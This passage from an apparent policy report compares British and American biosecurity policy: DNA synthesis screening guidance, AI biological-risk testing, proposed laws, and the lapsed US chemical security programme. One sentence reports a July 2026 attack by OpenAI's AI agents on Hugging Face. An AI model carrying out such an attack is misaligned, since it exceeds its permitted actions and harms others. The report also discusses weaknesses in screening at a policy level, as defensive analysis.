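The UK government considers itself on track to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028. Outside assessments have been more mixed. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the strategy "world-leading" but found delivery in the first year "slower than anticipated". Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, thought it better than its American equivalents of 2018 and 2022. He was also impressed that the British government reports on its own plans at all, which he considers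 Washington "remarkably bad" at doing.

The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research institute, welcomed the strategy in 2023 but called for "sustained attention on implementation". Its 2026 stocktake, excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, describes the strategy's approach as deterrence by denial, which means discouraging attackers by making them unlikely to succeed. Surveillance and vaccines do this by limiting the damage from an attack. Screening acts earlier by denying attackers the material, but it relies more on voluntary cooperation than any other part of the strategy.

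It is also hard to measure. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, asked the government for "specific, measurable targets" for each outcome. Screening comes under the outcome that Britain should be "a world leader in responsible innovation", but ministers set no target for that outcome on the share of suppliers that should screen.

### What the guidance asks for

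DSIT took outside advice before it wrote the guidance. In October 2023, CLTR ran a workshop for the department on the technical and policy difficulties of screening, which Nelson and Rose introduce in *Report launch*. A government panel of experts from industry, universities and think tanks also recommended publication. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), published on 8 October, sets out "baseline expectations" for everyone who supplies, uses or passes on synthetic DNA and RNA in the UK.

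| Who | Before supply | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Verify the customer and screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Keep records for at least three years |
| Resellers | Verify the customer | Keep records for at least three years |
| Makers of benchtop synthesizers | Verify the buyer, and build screening and user checks into the machine | Track transfers to new owners |
| Users | Provide their identity and purpose | Record orders that contain sequences of concern, and report transfers of machines |

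The 50-nucleotide minimum applied from the start, when American suppliers could still use 200-nucleotide windows. Suppliers look for the closest match to each 50-nucleotide stretch, or to the 16 amino acids it could code for, under much the same matching rule as the 2024 American framework. DSIT took its regulated organisms and toxins from existing British lists covering terrorism, animal disease, workplace safety and exports.

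DSIT defines a sequence of concern by what it does, as one "known to contribute to pathogenicity, virulence, or toxicity", but the test it gives suppliers depends on the lists. British guidance therefore shares the reliance on lists that American officials had planned to reduce in October 2026. DSIT lets suppliers use another method if they think it better, and asks researchers to develop ways of detecting orders that a customer has split among several companies.

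To verify a customer, a supplier collects a name, an address and a statement of purpose. It should also ask for at least one other item, such as a publication record, a VAT number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. Accepting different items helps small companies, which may have a VAT number but no publications. Suppliers should ask customers to update their details at least every 18 months.

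If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier should check why the customer wants it. DSIT lists warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain the intended use, insists on an unusual payment method or wants the package mislabelled. A supplier that still has doubts should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police. Even when it approves the order, it should keep a record of its decision and the reasons for three years. American policy now requires suppliers to keep records for eight years.

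DSIT's approach to benchtop synthesizers is in one respect more ambitious than the American one. Some machines run only on chemicals that their manufacturer sells. DSIT wants the manufacturer to verify anyone who buys those chemicals, even if they acquired the machine before the guidance existed. This could bring many older machines under some control, whereas the White House only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. However, DSIT's measure is voluntary and does not cover machines that run on ordinary laboratory chemicals.

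### Voluntary guidance and existing law

The guidance is voluntary, but the law already requires customers to do some of what it describes. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must notify the Home Office before it keeps or uses certain pathogens and toxins, including DNA that could produce them or make another organism more harmful. A laboratory that fails to comply risks a prison sentence of up to five years for those responsible. A separate licensing system covers dangerous animal pathogens. Anyone who develops a biological weapon can receive a life sentence under the Biological Weapons Act 1974.

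These laws cover private as well as publicly funded laboratories, so they leave a smaller gap between the two than the American screening policy does. But they mainly bind the person who holds the material. DSIT tells suppliers that they "must" ask a customer for proof of notification when an order contains a listed sequence. "Must" overstates the requirement, because the guidance is voluntary and the legal duty it cites is the customer's. A supplier that never screens orders will not know when to ask for proof, and an attacker will not volunteer that an order contains a listed sequence.

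Public research funding could have given the guidance more force, as it does in the United States. Since at least March 2025, a notice on the *Managing risks of research misuse policy* web page of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has recommended the guidance to researchers, but the notice does not make following it a condition of their grants. UKRI later updated its statement on research with potential for misuse, setting out what it expects of the people it funds. Such expectations may influence universities, which want to stay on good terms with their funders, but they would not apply to private buyers.

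### Two years of considering a law

In July 2025 the UK government promised to implement the guidance over the next 12 months, "including putting it on a statutory footing if deemed necessary and appropriate". DSIT commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to find out how many British users had adopted screening practices and what discouraged adoption, with a parallel survey for suppliers.

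CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in December 2025 and presented it to DSIT the following month. A member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of it. In a reply on 11 February, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the science minister Lord Vallance said DSIT was still monitoring how many people followed the guidance and whether it worked. He gave no opinion on CLTR's figures. The American group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful, writing in a January briefing that Britain had publicly promised to consider mandatory screening "in the coming months" (ARI, 2026).

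When the second progress report appeared on 14 July 2026, the survey was complete, but the UK government had not decided whether the guidance should have legal force. It planned to "determine" this within another year. It gave no figure for how many suppliers were screening, though that is the most useful fact for deciding whether a voluntary system is enough.

A month later, ministers seemed to be moving faster. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, cites unnamed people who said ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to make companies check that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. A government spokesperson did not confirm this, but said that Britain had been the second country to publish screening guidance and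 was "not standing still". The spokesperson also stressed the benefits of gene synthesis for medicine, food and clean energy. Ministers gave much the same reason in 2023 for wanting any measures to be proportionate.

The option described would put duties on DNA suppliers, although the headline suggests a law about AI. The firmest rules in the American approach also concern materials.

### Where the strategy meets AI policy

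British officials had linked AI to biological risk before the institute changed its name. In a statement to Parliament on 24 October 2024 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2024), the government listed "new standing capabilities to carry out sensitive testing of biological risks in AI models" among its work on biological security. It also announced a dialogue with the United States on the subject. In July 2025, the UK government reported that the testing capability was in place and that it had worked with companies as they developed their own thresholds. The institute's biological tests were therefore also part of biological security policy, which did not depend on whether ministers spoke of AI safety or AI security.

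Responsibility was divided between departments. The Cabinet Office coordinated the strategy, DSIT was responsible for the screening guidance and the AI Security Institute, and the Home Office received notifications about dangerous pathogens. Since Burnham abolished DSIT, AI testing has been in the Cabinet Office, which also coordinates the strategy. But if the screening guidance went to the new business department that absorbed much of DSIT, the teams responsible for the guidance and AI testing no longer share a minister.

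Ministers' language about AI also became more urgent after 2023, when they had mostly described opportunities. In July 2026 the UK government still celebrated an AI-designed vaccine from the University of Cambridge, but warned that AI and related technologies were changing faster than policy could, "creating gaps in oversight". Among other dangers, it said attackers could corrupt the biological data used to train AI models or tamper with equipment in automated laboratories. Darren Jones, then the minister in charge, said the strategy's aim for 2030 was also a key objective of the National Security Strategy.

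The report's most significant AI commitment is to "scope options to legislate", when Parliament has time, on several matters including "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". Labour's planned AI bill had not appeared, so ministers could use biological security as another route to a law affecting AI developers. But scoping options is only an early step towards a bill, and Burnham took office within weeks of the commitment.

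Ministers have also published guidance for organizations that hold large collections of British genomic data, and they plan to review whether to make it law. According to The Star, they were considering whether to intervene when AI companies partner with universities that hold large genomic datasets. This resembles the Johns Hopkins proposal to control access to the most dangerous data, though ministers may be at least as worried about losing control of a valuable national resource.

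The institute's test results have had no clear effect on screening policy. The UK government said its survey and its conversations with interested groups would inform changes to the guidance. It mentioned the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in the same part of the document, but only as a contribution to policy on AI and biology in general. Warnings by technology companies and scientists partly prompted the concern behind the reported plans of August 2026, and the institute's unpublished findings may also have influenced officials. But DSIT had no test results from the newest models when it wrote the guidance in 2024, and it had not revised the guidance by July 2026, seven months after the institute published evidence that AI helps novices write feasible laboratory protocols.

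A reasonable explanation is that screening works the same way whether an attacker learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook. Better chatbots therefore strengthen the case for screening without changing how a supplier should do it. This explanation does not cover biological design tools, because their output may evade the sequence comparison used in screening, but the institute has published much less about these tools than about chatbots.

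Screening also would not stop every attack that worries the British government. One of the strategy's current tasks is to review how easily people can obtain plants containing lethal toxins that they could extract, as the public inquiry into the Southport attack recommended. An attacker who used such plants would not need to order DNA. The report's strongest recent example of deliberate poisoning also has no stated connection with AI. Britain and four other European countries concluded that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine.

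### The case for and against a British mandate

Supporters of a British mandate make the same argument about fair competition as the American DNA companies. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, add that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. They cite an analysis, apparently CLTR's, that found screening in Britain yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 it costs.

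That ratio must rest on guesses about how often someone would attempt an attack and how often screening would prevent it, and nobody can check those guesses against experience. Even if the true benefits were only a third of the estimate, though, they would still slightly exceed the costs. But a small supplier pays for software and for staff to question customers, while the whole country benefits when an attack is prevented. In 2023 ministers promised to look for ways to reduce such costs for small businesses, and a law without free tools or official help would increase them.

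A more serious objection is that British laboratories can buy abroad. A law that covered only companies based in Britain could send careless or malicious customers to foreign suppliers while leaving British ones with the expense of screening. The Star notes that British regulation would have limited effect unless other major centres of gene synthesis act too. Parliament could extend the duty to any company that sells to British customers, as the proposed American Senate bill would for the United States. But Britain is a smaller market, so some foreign companies might stop selling there, and British authorities would find it hard to inspect the rest. Parliament could also require every laboratory in the country to use suppliers that screen. This would work well for universities, but a person planning an attack would break the rule.

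The objection is much weaker if Britain acts alongside larger markets. ARI reports that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. British and EU officials have held a technical exchange that covered screening, and Britain has signed an agreement with the United States on countering biological threats. Hopkins lists Britain, the EU and New Zealand among the places with their own screening initiatives.

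Ministers could therefore reasonably wait to see what the EU adopts and what standards NIST writes, so that companies do not face three different sets of rules. But if they wait, Britain may end up as one of the easier places to buy synthetic DNA without being questioned, and ministers will have less influence over the standards they later have to accept. They could avoid some of this by passing a short law now that requires screening and customer checks, and leaving the technical details to regulations that they can change as American and European standards develop.

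If the EU acts first and applies its rules to foreign sellers, British suppliers will have to screen orders from European customers even without a British law. A British law would then matter most for suppliers that sell only in Britain and for foreign companies that ship to Britain from countries with no screening rules.

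## What the cases share and where they differ

Officials mentioned biological weapons or the misuse of biology in most of the nine cases, but rarely required anyone outside government to address either.

| Case | What was named | Instrument | Whom it binds | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological weapons, first on the list | Voluntary testing agreements | Nobody | Still testing, with more staff but no legal powers |
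| Executive Order 14292 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Order of May 2025, research policy of July 2026 | Institutions with federal life-science money | Review system due to be complete in early 2027 |
| Developers' declarations | Help for people trying to make biological weapons | The companies' own safety frameworks | Large developers, under California law since January 2026 | Normal practice for leading models |
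| "Demonstrable risks" statement | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Statement by the Commerce Secretary | Nobody | Wording still in the US institute's remit |
| US institute (CAISI, now CAISSI) | The same three risks | Voluntary testing agreements | Nobody | Still testing, with little published on biology |
| AI Action Plan | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Recommendations to agencies | Nobody directly | Screening rules issued, model testing under way |
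| Open-weight models | Innovation and American influence, not misuse | Official encouragement | Nobody | Exempt from federal review of advanced models |
| US DNA screening | Misuse of synthetic DNA | NSTM-6, a condition of funding | Institutions with federal life-science money | In full force from October 2027 |
| UK DNA screening | Misuse of synthetic DNA | Guidance | Nobody | Ministers still considering a law |

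Both federal rules that bind people outside government are conditions of research funding. The White House can impose such conditions without Congress, but they apply only to institutions that accept the funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Some of that work takes place at universities with federal grants for other projects, and those universities must report dangerous research whoever pays for it, but neither rule covers a company with no federal grants.

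In Britain, older laws on dangerous pathogens cover every laboratory, while the newer measures on AI and DNA orders are voluntary. British ministers have done most of what they announced, but little of it is enforceable against companies. The Trump administration announced stricter rules and then issued them up to fifteen months late. In both countries, work that an agency was already doing, such as testing models, faced less delay than work that needed a new rule.

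"Biosecurity" also meant different things in different cases, so a government could keep using the word while working on a different problem. At the UK institute, it mostly meant what a chatbot might teach a novice. In Trump's research order, it included accidents by scientists who meant no harm. CAISI's one detailed biological result concerned how readily a Chinese model answers questions.

### Did Washington lose interest?

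In September 2026 ChinaTalk wrote that after the Trump administration promised new screening rules, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar". If that is right, attention to biosecurity lapsed after the political change, at least in the United States, from about late 2025 to the middle of 2026.

A good deal of evidence supports the claim. By November 2025 the White House had missed all three deadlines in Trump's research order, and his plan for an AI system to verify the weapons treaty had produced little more than a lunchtime event in Geneva. Hopkins lists 18 federal actions on DNA screening since 2022, including letters, bills and executive orders, but none between Trump's order of 5 May 2025 and a Senate bill of 29 January 2026. The list omits the AI Action Plan, so the actual gap is shorter, but it is still long for a subject on which Trump had set a 90-day deadline. Hopkins reports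 that cuts to staff and budgets stalled important biosecurity work at the health department.

Others in government remained active. Two senators from opposing parties introduced the January bill, and in February a California legislator introduced one to require screening in that state. CAISI continued to test AI models, though it is unclear how often it tested for biological risks. The research policy that OSTP dated 20 July 2026 was presumably also being drafted during this time.

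So the White House neglected screening for much of a year, but Washington as a whole did not forget biology. ChinaTalk's phrase also suggests that officials lost interest, but they might have cared about the rules and failed to write them because the White House had few biosecurity specialists left.

ChinaTalk attributes the revived concern to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June and the July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event convincingly explains the research policy, because Trump had ordered it more than a year earlier and the attack came only days before the date on the document. The two events may have hastened the November screening policy, but both mainly concerned computer security, so any effect on biosecurity policy was indirect.

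### Why biology stayed on the list

The most obvious explanation, that biological weapons suit a policy about enemies, fits only some of the cases. Terrorists and hostile states might use such weapons, and security agencies have long planned for that. The explanation accounts well for the wording of Kyle's announcement, Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan, and for CAISI's interest in Chinese models. It does not account for Executive Order 14292, which is mainly about scientists and their funders, or for the policy on open-weight models. A terrorist could use an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, but the White House saw rivalry with other countries as a reason to promote open-weight models.

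The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 explains the research order much better. It also influenced American DNA screening, because Trump put the screening deadline in the same order and the White House later issued NSTM-6 under that order. The dispute continued in 2026, when Anthony Fauci, a leading figure in the American response to the pandemic, testified at what Nextgov called a "contentious" Senate hearing the day after officials released the new research policy. But people who wanted to stop risky experiments had no particular reason to care about testing chatbots, and the dispute had no visible influence on the British cases.

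Support from both American parties helps to explain why Trump's advisers kept Biden's rule on buying screened DNA after Trump had revoked the AI order behind it. In Britain, Labour likewise kept a biological security strategy that the Conservatives had written. But agreement between parties does not always favour controls. Biden's officials had also advised against restricting open-weight models, so Trump inherited a policy of openness on them. Agreement has also not produced a federal law making DNA screening compulsory, although Hopkins' list includes screening bills from 2023 onwards.

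A more cynical explanation is that governments kept biology in their AI policy because they could address it without burdening AI companies. ChinaTalk recommends screening partly because it "imposes little cost on AI development itself". This explanation fits the Action Plan, American DNA screening and the promotion of open-weight models. It also fits the open letter of June 2026, although DNA makers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed it too, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*.

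The cost to DNA suppliers is also low on average because, according to ChinaTalk, firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Both figures can be right if a few large companies hold most of the capacity, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. An attacker looking for a careless supplier would care more about the hundreds of small ones than about the large firms that already screen.

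The low cost of screening is a better explanation of why governments chose it than of why they worried about biology. It does not explain the model tests or the developers' declarations, which take AI companies time and money. It also does not explain the delay, since a cheap and popular remedy should have arrived quickly.

The developers' warnings came too late to explain the first decisions. Kyle had renamed the UK institute, and Trump had signed his research order, before Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4. The companies may still have had some influence, because they had expressed concern earlier. Their warnings could better explain later events, including Lutnick's statement, which followed within weeks, and the June 2026 letter. The warnings had no evident effect on open-weight policy. The White House published its support for open models within a week of OpenAI treating a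 product as highly capable in biology.

Staffing seems to have affected how quickly and how well governments acted, but not whether they kept biology on the list. The UK institute kept the people who tested for biological risks, and it grew. American staffing was much less stable. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign within days of his becoming head of CAISI. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Most of the White House's biosecurity specialists had left too, yet the screening requirement stayed in place.

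None of these explanations covers all nine cases. The language of enemies and the laboratory dispute together explain nearly all the American government texts. Support from both parties and the low cost to AI companies help explain why the firmest rules were about DNA. Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because they fit the language of terrorism equally well, and the main American programme against them also had support from both parties.

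### Chemical weapons

Officials usually name chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and they test AI models for chemical risks too. In October 2026 Scale AI, working with the renamed US institute, published DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally got about half of the questions right and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially harmful. Scale wants to learn how much such answers help a novice, but the laboratory trial in biology showed that scores for models alone cannot establish this.

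Neither government seems to have followed this testing with a new check on chemical orders. The main US programme for securing dangerous chemicals had already ended.

The Department of Homeland Security set up that programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in 2007. Sites had to report any of over 300 listed chemicals that they held above a set quantity or concentration. Officials then decided which sites were at high risk. By 2023 they had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Each of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were to visit every two years. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from CAISI, ran the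 programme.

High-risk sites also had to have workers and unescorted visitors to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people, and over the years it had found 13 who were on the list. Being on the list does not prove that someone is planning an attack, but the checks cost CISA only about $500,000 a year, and one attacker inside a chemical plant could do enormous damage.

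Congress had extended CFATS four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, and the chemical distributors' trade association was pressing for renewal (HS Today, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*). Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023), and the programme expired on 28 July.

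The chemical plant security program has not returned. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes this largely to Senator Paul. That somewhat understates the other senators' responsibility, because one objection can block a faster process but cannot stop Senate leaders from scheduling an ordinary vote. However, Paul's position is stronger now because he chairs the Senate's homeland security committee.

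CFATS lapsed under Biden, before the security framing of 2025, and that framing has not brought it back. The voluntary help that remained has since shrunk. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* refers companies to ChemLock, a set of free services and advice, but the agency has stopped most ChemLock site assessments. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that the agency find a way for companies to have workers checked voluntarily. The department rejected this in August 2026, although CISA officials had told the auditors that the lack of checks left a significant risk.

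Meanwhile, members of Congress proposed biotechnology bills in September 2026 that would give CISA a larger role in biology, according to the National Law Review.

Britain is different because it has had a legal check on some chemical purchases for years. Under the Poisons Act 1972, as amended, members of the public need a Home Office licence to buy or possess certain poisons and explosives precursors (chemicals that can be used to make bombs). The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 separately bans chemical weapons and requires a licence for the most dangerous chemicals. The Poisons Act also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions in the chemicals it regulates, whereas British DNA suppliers have only guidance asking them to report suspicious orders.

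Both countries also belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike the treaty on biological weapons, it has an international inspectorate that visits chemical plants. This may be one reason neither government felt a need for something new.

Another reason is that screening orders works less well for chemicals than for DNA. A DNA order contains the complete sequence, but an order for a common industrial chemical reveals little about what the buyer will do with it, because it may have many legitimate uses. Chemicals go into 96% of American manufactured goods, by the department's estimate. The 45,000 facilities in the United States alone far outnumber the world's 700 or so known DNA suppliers. A living agent can multiply from a very small sample, so each order may be important. Chemicals do not reproduce, so it made sense for CFATS to concentrate on large stocks, but this meant that it never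 checked every purchase.

DNA companies also had their own screening system, which began several years before the government issued its first guidance in 2010, according to Epstein and colleagues. When Trump's officials missed their deadline, large suppliers could keep screening. Chemical companies had no such substitute when CFATS ended, because only the government can search the terrorist watchlist.

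The comparison suggests that neither security language nor agreement between parties is enough to keep a protection in place. CFATS had both, along with support from industry and a well-established terrorist threat. It lacked an inexpensive point of control that companies could run themselves, and a political movement like the one that formed around the laboratory dispute. One example cannot show which of these mattered more. The British rules on poisons show that a government can control chemical sales, at least to the public, if it wants to. The more practical lesson for supporters of DNA screening is that a popular bill with industry support can still fail in the Senate.

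### What the security label gains and loses

Political scientists call it securitization when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who helped develop the idea in the 1990s, argued that this makes extraordinary measures easier to justify and moves the issue out of ordinary political debate. Critics of the two renamed institutes made a similar point about AI. Carvao wrote that in AI governance "language is never neutral", because how officials describe an institution shows what they think it is for.

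The security label has brought some advantages. Security specialists can test for biological weapons with information that no university has, and companies may be more willing to give an agency access to a model without safeguards if the agency can keep secrets. In the United States, an administration that distrusted AI safety kept a testing body because it could present the work as national security, and Britain's institute grew under its new name.

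However, giving priority to "security" does not guarantee funding or legislation. Congress let CFATS, a counterterrorism programme, lapse. Computer security received more attention than biology in 2026, but the main law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats still expired briefly twice within about a year. In September 2026 Congress extended it only into early December, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. Paul had held up a longer renewal over concerns about free speech.

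The clearest loss is openness. A civilian body such as CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told Hindustan Times that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. A month before the reported pause in CAISI's public reports, officials told it to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A June 2026 White House memorandum on national security mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

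The parties to that dispute wanted different kinds of protection from security officials. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, argued for preserving CAISI's powers. David Sacks warned that too much testing by any agency could slow innovation. For biosecurity, the main danger was that the agencies taking over would concentrate on hacking, as Trump's June order did, while a civilian body with a wider remit lost influence.

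The UK institute has published more about its biological tests than CAISI has, even though it also works with security agencies and supporters of secrecy argue that detailed results could help an attacker. The difference therefore comes more from political choices than from the word "security".

Other harms have also lost attention, notably bias in Britain and misinformation in the United States. Kyle's reply that other officials can deal with bias makes some sense, since biologists who test for weapons are not the best people to study unfair hiring software. But those officials would need access to the same models.

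Khlaaf's demand for testers independent of industry is harder to answer. She directed it at the UK institute, but it applies more strongly to CAISI, which has to promote the companies it tests.

Whether the gains were worth the losses depends on what would have happened without the new label. In the United States, Trump's officials might well have closed a body still named a safety institute, and its biological testing would probably have ended or moved to agencies that publish nothing. There is much less reason to think Britain would have closed its institute. Labour had promised binding rules on AI in its manifesto and showed no sign of wanting to abolish the institute, which could probably have kept the biological tests, the larger staff and the work on bias under its old name.
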